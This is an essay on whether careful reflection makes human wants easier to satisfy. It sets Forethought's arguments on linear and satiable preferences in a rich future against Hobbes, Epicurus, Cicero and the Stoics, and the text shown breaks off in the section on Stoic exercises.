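# Does Reflection Lead to Contentment? Epicurean, Stoic, Buddhist and Daoist Teachings on Limiting Desire

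## What does it mean for wants to be satiable, and why would reflection change them?

Epicureanism, Stoicism, Buddhism and Daoism all teach people to limit their desires. Epicurus and the first Stoics taught in Athens around 300 BC. Buddhism began in northern India, probably in the fifth century BC, and the oldest Daoist texts developed in China during the fourth and third centuries BC. The four traditions disagree about much, including whether the self exists, but each holds that most people want more than they need because they have misunderstood something, and that a person who thought clearly would find a modest amount enough.

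Some philosophers today judge how good a future would be by what people would want after long and careful reflection, so it matters to them whether reflective people would be easy or hard to satisfy. Recent writing leans towards the view that they would be hard to satisfy, though mostly implicitly.

### Four ways value can grow

A want is satiable if some finite amount fully meets it, so that more adds nothing. For example, someone who wants to read every surviving play by Sophocles needs only seven plays. Value is bounded if it can approach a ceiling but never pass it, however many resources are added. Returns diminish when each additional unit adds less than the last. Value is linear if it doubles whenever the resources devoted to it double.

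Diminishing returns are easily confused with a ceiling. Here r is a person's resources, measured in years of comfortable income, and k and r* both equal 1. Each column below has its own scale, so only the change down a column is meaningful.

| Resources (r) | Linear: r | Diminishing, no ceiling: log2(r) | Bounded: 1 − e^(−r/k) | Satiable: min(r, r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
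| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | just under 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | just under 1 | 1 |

The logarithm rises by 1 each time r doubles, so going from one unit to two adds as much value as going from half a million to a million. Each further gain of 1 takes a larger increase in r, but the total has no upper limit. The bounded formula reaches 0.63 when r equals k and 0.99995 when r equals 10k, so all increases beyond 10k together add less than 0.00005. With min(r, r*), value stops rising once r reaches r*.

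Suppose four people each hold ten units, and each values them by a different one of the four formulas. Someone offers them a coin toss that will either double their holdings or halve them. The linear person accepts, since the average outcome is 12.5 units. The logarithmic person is indifferent, because doubling would raise their utility by as much as halving would lower it. The bounded person declines, because five units would lower their utility to 0.993 and twenty would add almost nothing. The satiable person is also indifferent, because even five units would be enough for them.

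A ceiling makes someone easy to satisfy only if it is low. Suppose k is a million and the person will never control more than ten thousand units. Ten thousand units then give a value of 0.00995 and five thousand give 0.00499, almost exactly half, so this person acts as if value were linear. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use this point in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future. If someone's value function covers the whole universe, and human beings can change the universe's total only slightly, that person will in practice weigh human choices linearly, even if the function has a ceiling.

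### Idealized preferences, and whose life a want is about

Idealized preferences are what a person would want after gaining full information, reasoning well and reflecting at length. Philosophers disagree about how this process should work and whether the resulting preferences would still be the person's own. Reflection could change what someone wants, or it could change only how much more of the same thing seems worth having.

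Wants can also be self-regarding, about one's own life, or other-regarding, about how the lives of others go. As a rough generalisation, self-regarding wants can be satiated and other-regarding wants cannot, since a person can eat only so much but the number of hungry strangers is very large. There are exceptions on both sides. A parent who cares only that two children do well has an other-regarding want that is easily satiated. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay from the same year, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone for whom the future is about as good as it can get once "me and my friends and family" live good lives and nothing abject happens elsewhere. They add that anyone reading their essay probably does not think like this.

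### The case that reflection makes people harder to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future, after great advances in AI, in which decision-makers are millions or even billions of times richer than people today. They say most people have self-interested preferences whose returns diminish fast and altruistic preferences whose returns diminish slowly or not at all. They model this as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on altruistic ends, and f flattens as x grows. While resources are scarce, nearly everything goes to x. Past a certain point, the next unit adds more utility as y, so all further resources go to altruistic ends, even if the person cares about them only weakly.

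Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a person's utility, leaving aside a third term, is √x + 0.025y, where x is dollars spent on basics such as food and shelter and y is dollars spent on running simulations of oneself. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to utility, which falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of simulations, when x reaches 400. Someone with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations, and someone who owned the whole $100 trillion in the example would also spend $400 on basics. The square root has no upper limit, so the want for basics is never satisfied in the strict sense, but beyond $400 another dollar adds more utility when spent on simulations.

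The good that takes over in that example is self-regarding, so the argument does not show that altruism will win out. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whichever preferences diminish most slowly, but warn that these "may not be altruistic at all". They find nothing incoherent in linear self-interest. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Other people might want to own more galaxies as collector's items, see more shrines to their own image, or have more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival.

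Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at how much billionaires give. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5% real return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Giving is a higher share of what they spend rather than reinvest, perhaps 20–50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not raise the altruistic share by much. Overall, they think a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends than now, but they see no strong reason to expect that most will. Since billionaires were not selected for having reflected on what they want, these figures don't show how reflection would change giving.

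The model also doesn't match how people behave now. People who learn that certain charities do far more good per dollar than they thought rarely move money to them from their other spending. Forethought suggests that they act as if they gave a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of aim, regardless of price. As such people get richer, they spend more on each aim but in the same proportions.

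The argument so far applies equally to people who never reflect. Reflection matters, first, because it might give a slowly diminishing aim to someone who lacked one. A person who had never cared about distant strangers might come to think that they matter a little, and even a little concern can be enough to direct most of a very large fortune to them. If the weight on the linear good in the square-root example is cut from 0.025 to one millionth, the owner of $100 trillion spends $250 billion on basics, a quarter of one per cent of the total, and everything else still goes to the linear good.

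Reflection might also correct inconsistent judgments about quantity. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people who imagine an ideal future are not sensitive enough to its possible scale. Suppose someone believes that a flourishing town is worth the same wherever it stands and however many other towns flourish far away, but values a thousand such towns hardly more than ten. These beliefs are inconsistent. If each town independently adds the same value, then total value is linear in the number of towns, and a thousand are worth a hundred times as much as ten. Forethought cites a similar result in population ethics. Given some standard technical axioms, only views that are linear in population size, at a given level of wellbeing, make the value of doing good here independent of how much good exists elsewhere.

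Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that linear views can seem fanatical. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a solar system that is home to a hundred billion free and happy people. Somebody who finds that intolerable might restore consistency by giving up the independence of the towns and accepting a ceiling on value instead. The usual axioms of expected utility, when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, also require value to be bounded. Thinking about quantity probably makes size matter more than it does in offhand judgment, but it need not lead all the way to linearity. It also bears mainly on what people want for others, since the example of the towns gives nobody a reason to want a second house for themselves.

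Hardly anyone directly asserts that idealization makes wants less satiable. The plainest statement is a single sentence in *Convergence and Compromise*, where Moorhouse and MacAskill write that reflection aided by superintelligent AI "might plausibly" make people much more likely to adopt linear views that do not discount the future. They raise this as a counterargument in a discussion of bargaining and do not defend it further. In *No Easy Eutopia* they make the weaker claim that there is little reason to think more reflection would make people's moral views easier to satisfy. MacAskill expects to have cosmic-scale preferences on reflection mainly if very different beings would converge on the same values, and to stay closer to present common sense if they would not.

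In the comments on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant considered the results of "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The participant predicted that their own selfish desires would "get saturated almost immediately", leaving the rest of the reachable universe for the welfare of other minds. They would be content with what they had for themselves but have an almost unlimited desire to benefit others. Forethought's 2026 article also leans towards linear preferences, in which value keeps rising in proportion to resources, because very rich people would soon satisfy their other wants. But it is "massively uncertain" about what people will want in the long run.

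### Hobbes on power after power

An older argument for endless desire depends on neither great wealth nor idealization. In the chapter on manners in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denies that there is a final end or greatest good of the kind described by "the old moral philosophers". He says happiness in this life is a continual progress of desire from one object to another, not "the repose of a mind satisfied". People want to secure the way to whatever they will desire later, not just to enjoy a thing once. Hobbes therefore ascribes to people everywhere "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which stops only when they die.

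Hobbes attributes this search for power to insecurity, and not always to greed. Even a man who could be content with moderate power, he writes, may seek more because he cannot otherwise secure the means to live well that he already has. In chapter 17, Hobbes says people accept the restraint of government because they foresee their own preservation and "a more contented life thereby". If insecurity drives the search for power, a state that removed the insecurity should slow the search.

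His remarks about kings complicate this. Kings have the greatest power, and they work to secure it at home by laws and abroad by wars. Once it is secure, a new desire follows. Some want fame from new conquests, others want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want to be admired for their skill in some art.

Hobbes therefore seems to hold two views. One is that people pursue power as long as they are insecure, so a guaranteed living would remove the main reason for it. The other is that people never stop moving from one desire to the next, even when they are secure. He says that a man whose desires are at an end can no more live than one whose senses have stopped. But someone can have an endless series of desires without desiring an endless quantity. A person who wants supper, then music, then sleep, and tomorrow wants three other things, never stops wanting and may never need more than r*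 in a day. That person's total demand grows only with the length of their life, which is how it could come to resemble a wish for 2,000 years of bliss. The conqueror is a harder case, because fame from *new* conquest requires new territory, and because no amount of resources can put everyone first.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) suggests that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so the preference implies diminishing returns to power. The paper gives no data for this preference, but it fits Hobbes's view that people seek power out of insecurity better than it fits the view that their ambition is boundless.

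### Easygoing and fussy views

Whether wants are satiable affects how many possible futures count as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if, on that view, a wide range of futures is close in value to the best feasible one, and fussy if only a narrow range is. "Close" means at least 90% of the best feasible value. On their scale, the best future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than the other future for certain. For a person with satiable wants, or a low ceiling, one peaceful and prosperous solar system may already be close. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in twenty billion of the best feasible value. (A low ceiling is not quite enough to make a view easygoing, since someone who tallies goods and bads separately may think that a very small amount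 of suffering spoils an otherwise splendid future.) Bostrom and colleagues describe values as "resource-satiable" if a minute fraction of a very rich world's resources would fulfil them. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would pay every living person $40,000 a year. People with such values would hardly need to compete for resources, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains from compromise among people with linear views, since each has a different best use for every galaxy.

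The four traditions dispute an early premise of the case, that someone could think clearly and at length and still want another thousand years of bliss or another galaxy. Epicureans, Stoics, Buddhists and Daoists answer that such wants rest on mistakes and weaken as the person comes to recognize them. On this account, people who reflect well learn that r* was always lower than they supposed, rather than finding a new use for each increase in wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a similar outcome as a danger, that people might engineer their own preferences until "tragically mediocre circumstances" satisfied them. Epicurus would have said that there was nothing to engineer, because pleasure has a limit that is easy to reach.

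## Why did Epicurus think pleasure has a limit?

Epicurus (341–270 BC) was a hedonist, meaning he held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. He concluded that someone who is not hungry, thirsty, cold or afraid already has the greatest pleasure possible, even though hedonists seem bound to want as much pleasure as they can get, for as long as they can get it.

Most of Epicurus's reasoning is lost. Ancient readers credited him with more than three hundred works, but according to Mathew Wenham's *On Cicero's Interpretation of Katastematic Pleasure in Epicurus* (2009), what remains is three letters, forty maxims, a further collection of 81 sayings and fragments of one large treatise. The argument about desire comes mainly from the maxims, called the *Principal Doctrines*, and the Letter to Menoeceus, which Diogenes Laertius copied into a biography of Epicurus in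 *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925) in the third century AD. Both are summaries that students were supposed to memorize, and they omit steps that later readers have had to supply.

### From needing no more to having the most

In the Letter to Menoeceus, Epicurus divides desires into natural ones and groundless, or more literally "empty", ones. Some natural desires are necessary for happiness, for the body's comfort or for life itself. Someone who understands this will direct every choice towards a healthy body and a calm mind, because people do everything to escape pain and fear. Once they have escaped both, they don't need to look for anything more. People need pleasure, Epicurus writes, only when its absence hurts. He adds that plain food gives as much pleasure as a costly diet once the pain of hunger has gone.

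This shows at most that a person free from pain needs no more pleasure. More might still be available, just as a guest who has eaten enough doesn't need dessert but may enjoy it. Epicurus denies that more is available. In Doctrines 3 and 18, he says that pleasure is greatest when all pain has gone, and that bodily pleasure can then vary but not grow. On his view, dessert would vary the guest's pleasure without increasing it.

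Cicero gives a fuller version in the first book of *De Finibus* (45 BC), a dialogue in which a Roman named Torquatus defends Epicurus. As Phillip Mitsis reports in *Pleasure, Happiness, and Desire* (1988), Torquatus argues that anyone aware of their own condition must be in either pleasure or pain, with no neutral state between. It follows that complete absence of pain is a pleasure, but not that it is the greatest one. Similarly, every temperature is either below freezing or not, but that does not make freezing point the highest temperature.

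Mitsis offers a way to fill this gap. He thinks Epicurus used "pleasure" to mean having one's natural needs met, whereas the British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick treated it as a sensation that varies in amount. A need is either met or unmet, and someone who is no longer hungry cannot become any less hungry. On this reading, pleasure has a limit by definition, so anyone who rejects the limit must also reject the definition.

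Epicurus says in Doctrine 18 that mental pleasure has its own limit, which people reach by thinking through whatever has frightened them most. He wanted his students to study physics so that they would learn that the gods take no interest in human affairs and that the dead feel nothing, and would stop being afraid.

People also use reflection to find the limit of bodily pleasure. In Doctrine 20 Epicurus says that the flesh takes pleasure to be unlimited, and that the mind has to work out its limit. He says more bluntly in the *Vatican Sayings*, a collection named after the library that held the manuscript, that people are wrong to think the belly is insatiable and have a false idea of how much filling it needs.

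### Sorting the wish for a grander house

Doctrine 29 divides desires into three classes: those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are neither and come from groundless opinion. Tim O'Keefe reports in *The Normativity of Nature in Epicurean Ethics and Politics* (2021) that an ancient commentator gave as respective examples a drink when thirsty, expensive food, and crowns and statues in one's honour. Under Doctrine 26, a desire is unnecessary if it causes no pain when unmet. According to Doctrine 15, the wealth that nature requires is limited and easy to get, but the wealth that empty opinion requires recedes to infinity.

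Suppose a woman owns a small house with a sound roof and wants a grander one. Her desire for shelter is natural and necessary, and her house already meets it. She does not need a grander one for life or comfort. It is harder to say whether her wish for one is merely natural or empty, partly because the texts conflict. In Doctrine 30, Epicurus says that groundless opinion produces some natural desires that people pursue intensely even though they cause no pain when unmet. That seems to class the same desire as both natural and empty.

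The classicist Julia Annas resolves this with an example that O'Keefe discusses. The desire for food is necessary. The desire for lobster is merely natural as long as the person will happily eat something else, but it becomes empty once they believe they need lobster and feel deprived without it. O'Keefe accepts most of this, though he argues against Annas that the Epicureans counted even the general desire for sex as unnecessary. If Annas is right, whether the woman's wish is merely natural or empty depends on how she holds it. It is merely natural if she would like a bigger house that came up cheaply but would forget about it if none did. It is empty if she can't rest while her neighbour's house is larger, and the next house is then unlikely to satisfy her because she has no particular size in mind that would be enough.

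In Saying 71, Epicurus recommends asking about each desire what will happen to you if you satisfy it, and what will happen if you don't.

| What she wants | If she gets it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| A dry, warm room | Cold and damp stop hurting her | They go on hurting her |
| A room with a view, at little cost | Her pleasure varies | She lacks nothing she needs |
| A grander house than her neighbour's | She has debts, and the neighbour may build higher | She suffers only while she believes she needs it |

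The question helps people notice drawbacks they tend to forget when they want something badly. But the answers in the second row depend on the assumption that a varied pleasure is no greater than a plain one. Someone who thinks the view would make her happier every morning for thirty years can ask the same question and still buy the house, so the question cannot by itself establish that pleasure has a limit.

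How Epicureans treated a desire also depended on its kind. O'Keefe explains that they tried to dissolve empty desires by exposing the false beliefs behind them, but thought people could only manage natural ones such as sexual desire. In terms of the earlier formulas, a necessary desire has a low r* and an empty desire has none. Epicurus expects reflective people to demand less mainly because their unlimited wants disappear, not because they find some large amount that would satisfy them. His follower, the Roman poet Lucretius, describes a man who hurries back and forth between his town house and his villa, unaware that he is driven by a fear of death that a third house would not relieve.

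### How much property a philosopher should keep

According to Saying 33, someone who is free from hunger, thirst and cold, and "expects to remain so", could rival Zeus in happiness. The expectation matters because someone who has bread today but expects none tomorrow has a reason to be afraid. Like Hobbes, Epicurus thinks people often seek power or fame for safety, but he thinks they overestimate how much safety requires and that the pursuit tends to make them less safe. In Saying 67, he warns that people can hardly become rich without serving crowds or kings.

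Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BC, discussed how much a philosopher should own in a treatise on property management that survives on a charred papyrus from Herculaneum. He follows Metrodorus, Epicurus's close associate, in arguing against the Cynics, who gave up their possessions and begged. Property brings some trouble, he says, but having none brings more. He names no sum, but thinks a philosopher should keep enough to live without daily worry. The philosopher should not toil to increase it, though he may accept more if it comes easily and does no harm. Philodemus thinks the best income is what grateful students give, and the next best comes from land that other people farm. He rejects soldiering and mining as ways to make a living.

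Philodemus thinks that having enough takes much more than bread and water. A landowner who is free to talk philosophy with his friends because labourers, some of them probably slaves, work his land is richer than most people of his time. The amount is still finite, and Epicurus himself says in Saying 63 that simple living also has a limit, and that overlooking it is as bad a mistake as extravagance. But if having enough includes security and leisure, r* depends on how dangerous the world is and on who does the work.

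### Pleasure at rest and pleasure in motion

In a lost work that Diogenes Laertius quotes, Epicurus describes peace of mind and freedom from pain as pleasures of rest, and joy and delight as pleasures of motion. Scholars call the first kind katastematic, from the Greek word for a settled condition, and the second kinetic. They disagree about what counts as motion.

Mitsis holds the older view, which goes back to Cicero, that eating when hungry is a moving pleasure and no longer being hungry is a static one. White bread and brown bread give different moving pleasures but lead to the same static pleasure, so pleasure gives no reason to prefer either. It does give a reason not to become attached to one of them, since a person who has learned to despise brown bread will suffer when there is no white.

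David Wolfsdorf disagrees in *Epicurus on εὐφροσύνη and ἐνέργεια (DL 10.136)* (2020), arguing that moving pleasures depend on a body or mind already in good condition. Part of the evidence is Doctrine 3, where Epicurus says that wherever pleasure is present there is no pain. The relief of drinking while still thirsty would mix pleasure with pain. *Philosophies of Happiness* (2017) similarly treats moving pleasures as embellishments of a life already at peace.

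A few scholars doubt that the distinction matters, or even that Epicurus made it. Boris Nikolsky, in *Epicurus On Pleasure* (2001), points out that only a few sources mention it, and not the most reliable ones. Justin Gosling and Christopher Taylor, who think it was unimportant to Epicurus, cite a fragment in which he says he cannot conceive of the good without the pleasures of taste, sex, hearing and sight. This is odd for someone who ranked a state of rest above all of them. Wolfsdorf replies that the sensory pleasures reveal the static one, because people who enjoy their food show that their bodies are working well.

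The dispute affects how attractive the Epicurean life looks more than it affects where the limit is. If moving pleasures are mainly a means of ending pain, there seems to be little left to enjoy once the pain has ended. If they depend on the absence of pain, the contented person has a life full of them, and Wolfsdorf mentions teaching, meals and the company of friends. On both readings, these pleasures add variety but cannot increase pleasure beyond the limit.

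### Callicles and the jars

In Plato's *Gorgias*, written some decades before Epicurus was born, an ambitious Athenian named Callicles takes the opposite view. He says that people who want to live well should let their appetites grow as large as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. When Socrates suggests that those who need nothing are happy, Callicles answers that stones and corpses would then be happiest.

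Socrates then describes two men who each own many jars, for wine, honey, milk and other liquids that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, and when he has filled them he can rest. The other man's jars leak, so he must keep refilling them day and night or suffer extreme pain. Callicles is unmoved. He says the man with full jars no longer has any pleasure, because living pleasantly consists in having as much as possible flow in. Socrates asks whether someone who itched and could scratch all his life would then be happy.

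An Epicurean can reasonably reply to the comparison with stones that stones feel nothing, while a person at rest tastes, talks and remembers. The larger claim is harder to answer. If the pleasure of drinking depends on thirst, then bigger appetites bring more pain as well as more relief, and it is not clear that anyone is better off for having them. Epicurus leaves even this open to experience, saying in Doctrine 10 that he would find no fault with profligates if their pleasures freed them from fear and taught them to limit their desires. Mitsis adds that anyone who wants to satisfy appetites next year as well as tonight must restrain some of them now, which rules out the unlimited indulgence Callicles recommends.

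These replies work against Callicles, but less well against a prudent sensualist who cultivates a few expensive tastes, can afford them and puts up with an occasional disappointment. Boredom is also a difficulty, because if sameness pains someone, variety removes a pain and so becomes necessary by the test in Doctrine 26. Epicurus blames the endless appetite for change on ingratitude (Saying 69), which may be true of some restless people but hardly of everyone who suffers from monotony.

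The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, recognized only pleasures of motion. Mitsis reports Cicero's version of their complaint, that calm is the highest good of a corpse. The Cyrenaics valued happiness only for the particular pleasures in it, and saw no reason to manage present desires for the sake of future ones. Epicurus replied that the body feels only the present, while the mind also feels the past and the future, so mental pleasures and pains are greater. Mitsis doubts that this settles the matter on hedonist grounds, because Cyrenaics can say they enjoy themselves more by not looking ahead. That seems right, but people who care only about the present episode have no use for a thousand more years, so the Cyrenaics give little support to the idea that clear thinking makes wants grow without end.

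### Why unlimited time would hold no more pleasure

Epicurus writes in Doctrine 19 that unlimited and limited time contain equal pleasure, if one measures the limits of pleasure by reason. In Doctrine 20 he adds that a mind which has understood this has a complete life and no longer needs unlimited time. It does not avoid pleasure, and at death it does not leave "as if it still lacked any portion of the good life". In the Letter to Menoeceus he says that the wise choose the more pleasant time over the longer, just as people choose the more pleasant dish over the larger one.

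Epicurus needs this claim as well as the limit at each moment. Suppose a contented person gets one unit of pleasure a year, and that this is the maximum. A hedonist who adds up the years will count 80 units in a life of 80 years and 800 in a life of 800, so the total grows in proportion to the length of life even though pleasure at any time has a limit. If Doctrine 18 were true and Doctrine 19 false, people whose daily wants could be fully satisfied could still want to live for ever, and would want whatever resources that took.

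Mitsis accepts the strong reading of Epicurus, on which a life can be complete and gain nothing from more years, just as a complete play gains nothing from a sixth act. He rejects a milder reading, suggested to him by the classicist David Sedley, on which Epicurus means only that a longer life never reaches a higher level of pleasure than a shorter one. If that were all Epicurus meant, further years at the same level would be worth having, death would take them away, and he could not maintain that death is nothing to us. On the strong reading, someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 is mistaken. Epicureans may enjoy another year if they get it, but they do not need it, and they lose nothing if they die first.

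Lucretius defends the idea that pleasure has a limit with the image of a leaking vessel. In the third book of *On the Nature of Things*, he imagines Nature rebuking an old man who complains that he must die. She argues that if his past life pleased him, and its good things did not drain away as if from such a vessel, he should leave like a guest who has had enough. If they did drain away, he has no reason to ask for more, since that will drain away too. Nature adds that she has nothing new to offer him, even if he outlived every generation. Lucretius later interprets the myth of the young women who must forever pour water into a leaking vessel as a picture of people who are never satisfied with what each season brings.

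The old man can answer that the vessel held, that he is grateful for what is in it, and that he would like to see his granddaughter grow up. A guest may have dined well and still have reason to stay for the conversation. Lucretius has to assume that the remaining years would bring nothing new, which is more plausible of meals than of a child or an unfinished book. He has a second argument, which Mitsis finds interesting but not free of problems. He argues that, since nobody minds having missed the ages before they were born, people cannot care about the length of their existence for its own sake. But people often care more about the future than the past in other matters, such as whether an operation is over or still to come.

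Cicero also objected that Epicurus treats duration as important for pain but not for pleasure. Epicurus comforts the sick in Doctrine 4 by saying that severe pain is brief, which is comforting only if the duration of pain matters. But if a month of toothache is worse than a minute of it, a month without toothache ought to be better than a minute without it. An Epicurean could answer that pain is a lack, while pleasure is a complete state that more time doesn't improve. No surviving text contains an argument for that difference, and I see no way to derive it from hedonism alone, so Cicero's objection stands.

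### Cicero on the two meanings of pleasure

Cicero's main charge, in the second book of *De Finibus*, is that Epicurus uses the word "pleasure" both for an active stirring of the senses, which is what everyone understands by it, and for mere painlessness. Wenham traces this to Plato, for whom pleasure was the perception of a lack being filled. Following that theory, Cicero took painlessness, or static pleasure, to be a state in which one feels nothing. But Epicurus judged every good by feeling, so he would hardly have placed the highest good in a state without it. Wenham concludes that static pleasure is an experience like any other pleasure. Wolfsdorf instead answers the charge by saying that both kinds of pleasure share freedom from pain.

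These replies make it unlikely that Epicurus was simply confused, but Wenham's and Mitsis's defences of him conflict. If static pleasure is something people feel, they might be able to feel it more strongly or for longer, and Epicurus needs to explain why they cannot. If it consists in having one's needs met, it has a limit, but a person's pleasure may not match how their life seems to them. Cicero complained that Epicurus treats needs and desires as the same thing, and Mitsis illustrates the problem with a prisoner on hunger strike whose guards force-feed him. The guards have met his need for food, but few people would say they had given him pleasure. Doctrine 4 also counts against the all-or-nothing reading, because Epicurus says there that long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain in the body, which suggests that both come in amounts.

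Cicero also attacks the Epicurean argument that pleasure must be good because newborn animals seek it before anyone has taught them anything. He asks which pleasure they seek. A baby wants milk and play, which are pleasures of motion, so its behaviour cannot show that the pleasure of rest is best. O'Keefe interprets the argument more modestly, as claiming that infants show what creatures pursue for its own sake, while adults must reason out how to get it. This interpretation preserves the premise that pleasure is good, but infants' behaviour still doesn't show that pleasure has a natural limit.

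Mitsis thinks the limit rests on a view of happiness that Epicurus shared with other Greek philosophers. Happiness must be complete and self-sufficient, and for Epicurus it must also be entirely within a person's control. People who want only what is easy to get rarely depend on luck. But this requirement does not come from hedonism, and it could imply that people should have hardly any desires at all, since that would be safest. If Epicurus relaxes it, he has to admit that people may reasonably risk frustration to develop a talent or pursue a difficult goal. For Epicurus, the pain of fearing loss outweighed the appeal of such gains. Someone who has thought just as carefully, and has no false beliefs about death or the gods, might reach the opposite judgment.

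## How did the Stoics separate happiness from possessions?

Epicurus argued that people need little to be happy. The Stoics argued that happiness depends only on how well people think and choose, so no amount of money, health or time makes anyone happier. They still thought it reasonable to earn a living and look after one's health, and Seneca, one of the best-known Stoics, was among the richest men in Rome.

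The school took its name from the painted porch, or *stoa*, where its founder, Zeno of Citium, taught. Chrysippus worked out much of the theory later in the third century BC. Their books have not survived. The main source for the argument about wealth is the third book of Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation), in which the Roman senator Cato speaks for the school. Two later Stoics had more to say about practice. Seneca, an adviser to the emperor Nero, wrote the letters in *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65* to his friend Lucilius. Epictetus had been a slave, and his student Arrian compiled his advice in a short manual, the *Enchiridion*, usually called the Handbook.

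### How an opinion becomes a desire

Suppose the woman with the small, sound house walks past a mansion, and it strikes her that owning it would be good. The Stoics called this an impression, and it can be true or false. She doesn't yet want the mansion. She can assent to the impression, reject it or suspend judgment. If she assents, that assent is her desire for the mansion.

*What Is and Is Not in Our Control*, a commentary on the first chapter of the Handbook from Dickinson College Commentaries, illustrates this with two thoughts, that money is a good thing and that one should pursue it. The Stoics called an excessive impulse that conflicts with reason a passion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism, every passion involves the same two kinds of judgment, that something is good or bad and that a certain response to it is appropriate. Appetite is the passion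 directed at a supposed future good. In the Stoics' view, both of the woman's judgments are false, since the mansion is not a good and longing would be the wrong response even if it were.

The Stoics held that every longing for wealth is an opinion, so people who give up the opinion also give up the longing. Plato had placed appetite in a part of the soul that lacks reason, where argument can restrain it but hardly remove it. The Stoics denied that an adult's mind has any such part. They also differed from Epicurus, who expected correct beliefs to dissolve only empty desires.

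Many people will say that they stopped believing long ago that money is good, yet still want it. Chrysippus compared someone in a passion to a runner, who can't stop at once. The Stoics also accepted that even a wise person may feel first stirrings of emotion before assenting to anything. These ideas can explain a brief pang or a desire that is slow to fade. But if the longing lasts for years, a Stoic has to say that the person still believes money is good, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

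### Why wealth is not a good

The Stoics reserved the word "good" for what makes a human life go better, and they thought only virtue did so. They defined virtue as perfected reason, which includes knowing what to choose, what to endure and what to give to others.

Diogenes Laertius recorded a Stoic argument that compares the good with heat. Just as hot things warm and never chill, good things must benefit and never harm. Wealth and health do no more benefit than harm, so they aren't good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics* takes this to mean that people can use wealth well or badly. That would show only that wealth isn't always good, just as a medicine that poisons some patients may still cure others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics made the stronger claim that wealth never benefits anyone, even a person who uses it well. Any benefit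 must then come entirely from how the person uses it, which their opponents denied.

Cato argues that whatever is good is praiseworthy, and whatever is praiseworthy is morally honourable, so whatever is good is morally honourable. He knows that critics reject the first premise, and he defends it by arguing that what is good is desirable, what is desirable is pleasing, what is pleasing is esteemed, and what is esteemed is worthy of praise. But people can be pleased with fine weather, and think it worth having, without praising it.

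His account of how people grow up is more persuasive. He says that infants are attached to themselves, and so seek food and safety before they have felt any pleasure. Once people can reason, they notice the order and harmony in good conduct, and come to value it far above the things they first pursued. Cato compares this to a man who comes to care more for a new friend than for the person who introduced them. The comparison helps explain why someone would rank virtue first, but it gives no reason to think that the things they pursued earlier no longer matter.

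### Selecting without desiring

If possessions have no bearing on happiness, people seem to have no reason to prefer eating to going hungry. Aristo, an early Stoic, accepted that nothing apart from virtue and vice is preferable to anything else. Cato objects that this would throw life into confusion and leave wisdom with no function.

Most Stoics divided the things that make no difference to happiness, known as indifferents, into preferred, dispreferred and neutral ones. Health, sound senses, reputation and wealth are preferred. They suit human nature, and people normally have good reason to take them, which gives them what scholars call selective value. Sickness and poverty are dispreferred. Neutral matters include whether the number of hairs on one's head is odd or even. Zeno took the term "preferred" from the royal court, where people speak of promoting officials but not the king, who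 already ranks above them.

Cato uses an archer to explain how someone can pursue a thing without desiring it. The archer's goal is to do everything he can to aim straight. Cato says that hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". If a gust carries the arrow wide, the archer has still shot well. In the same way, the woman may visit the mansion, work out what she can afford and make a sensible offer. If another buyer outbids her, she has lost nothing that she counted as good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes virtuous people's wishes as made "with reservation", meaning that they want something if it is fated to happen.

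Real archers, however, practise because it matters whether they hit something. Ancient critics posed a related dilemma, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If health contributes to happiness, it is a good, whatever the Stoics call it. If it does not, Stoics who pursue health are pursuing something other than happiness, although they said that people should do everything for the sake of happiness. The scholar Jacob Klein replies that a Stoic selects health because, given what people can know about the future, doing so is usually the best way to follow the plan of Zeus, whose reason orders the universe. On his reading, judging this well is part of happiness, whether or not health follows. This makes the theory consistent, but the reason for pursuing health then depends on a belief in providence.

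### The exercises

Stoic teachers did not expect a single good argument to change anyone. Epictetus told beginners to give up desire entirely for now, because nothing worth desiring was yet within their reach. He told them to pursue ordinary things lightly and with reservations.

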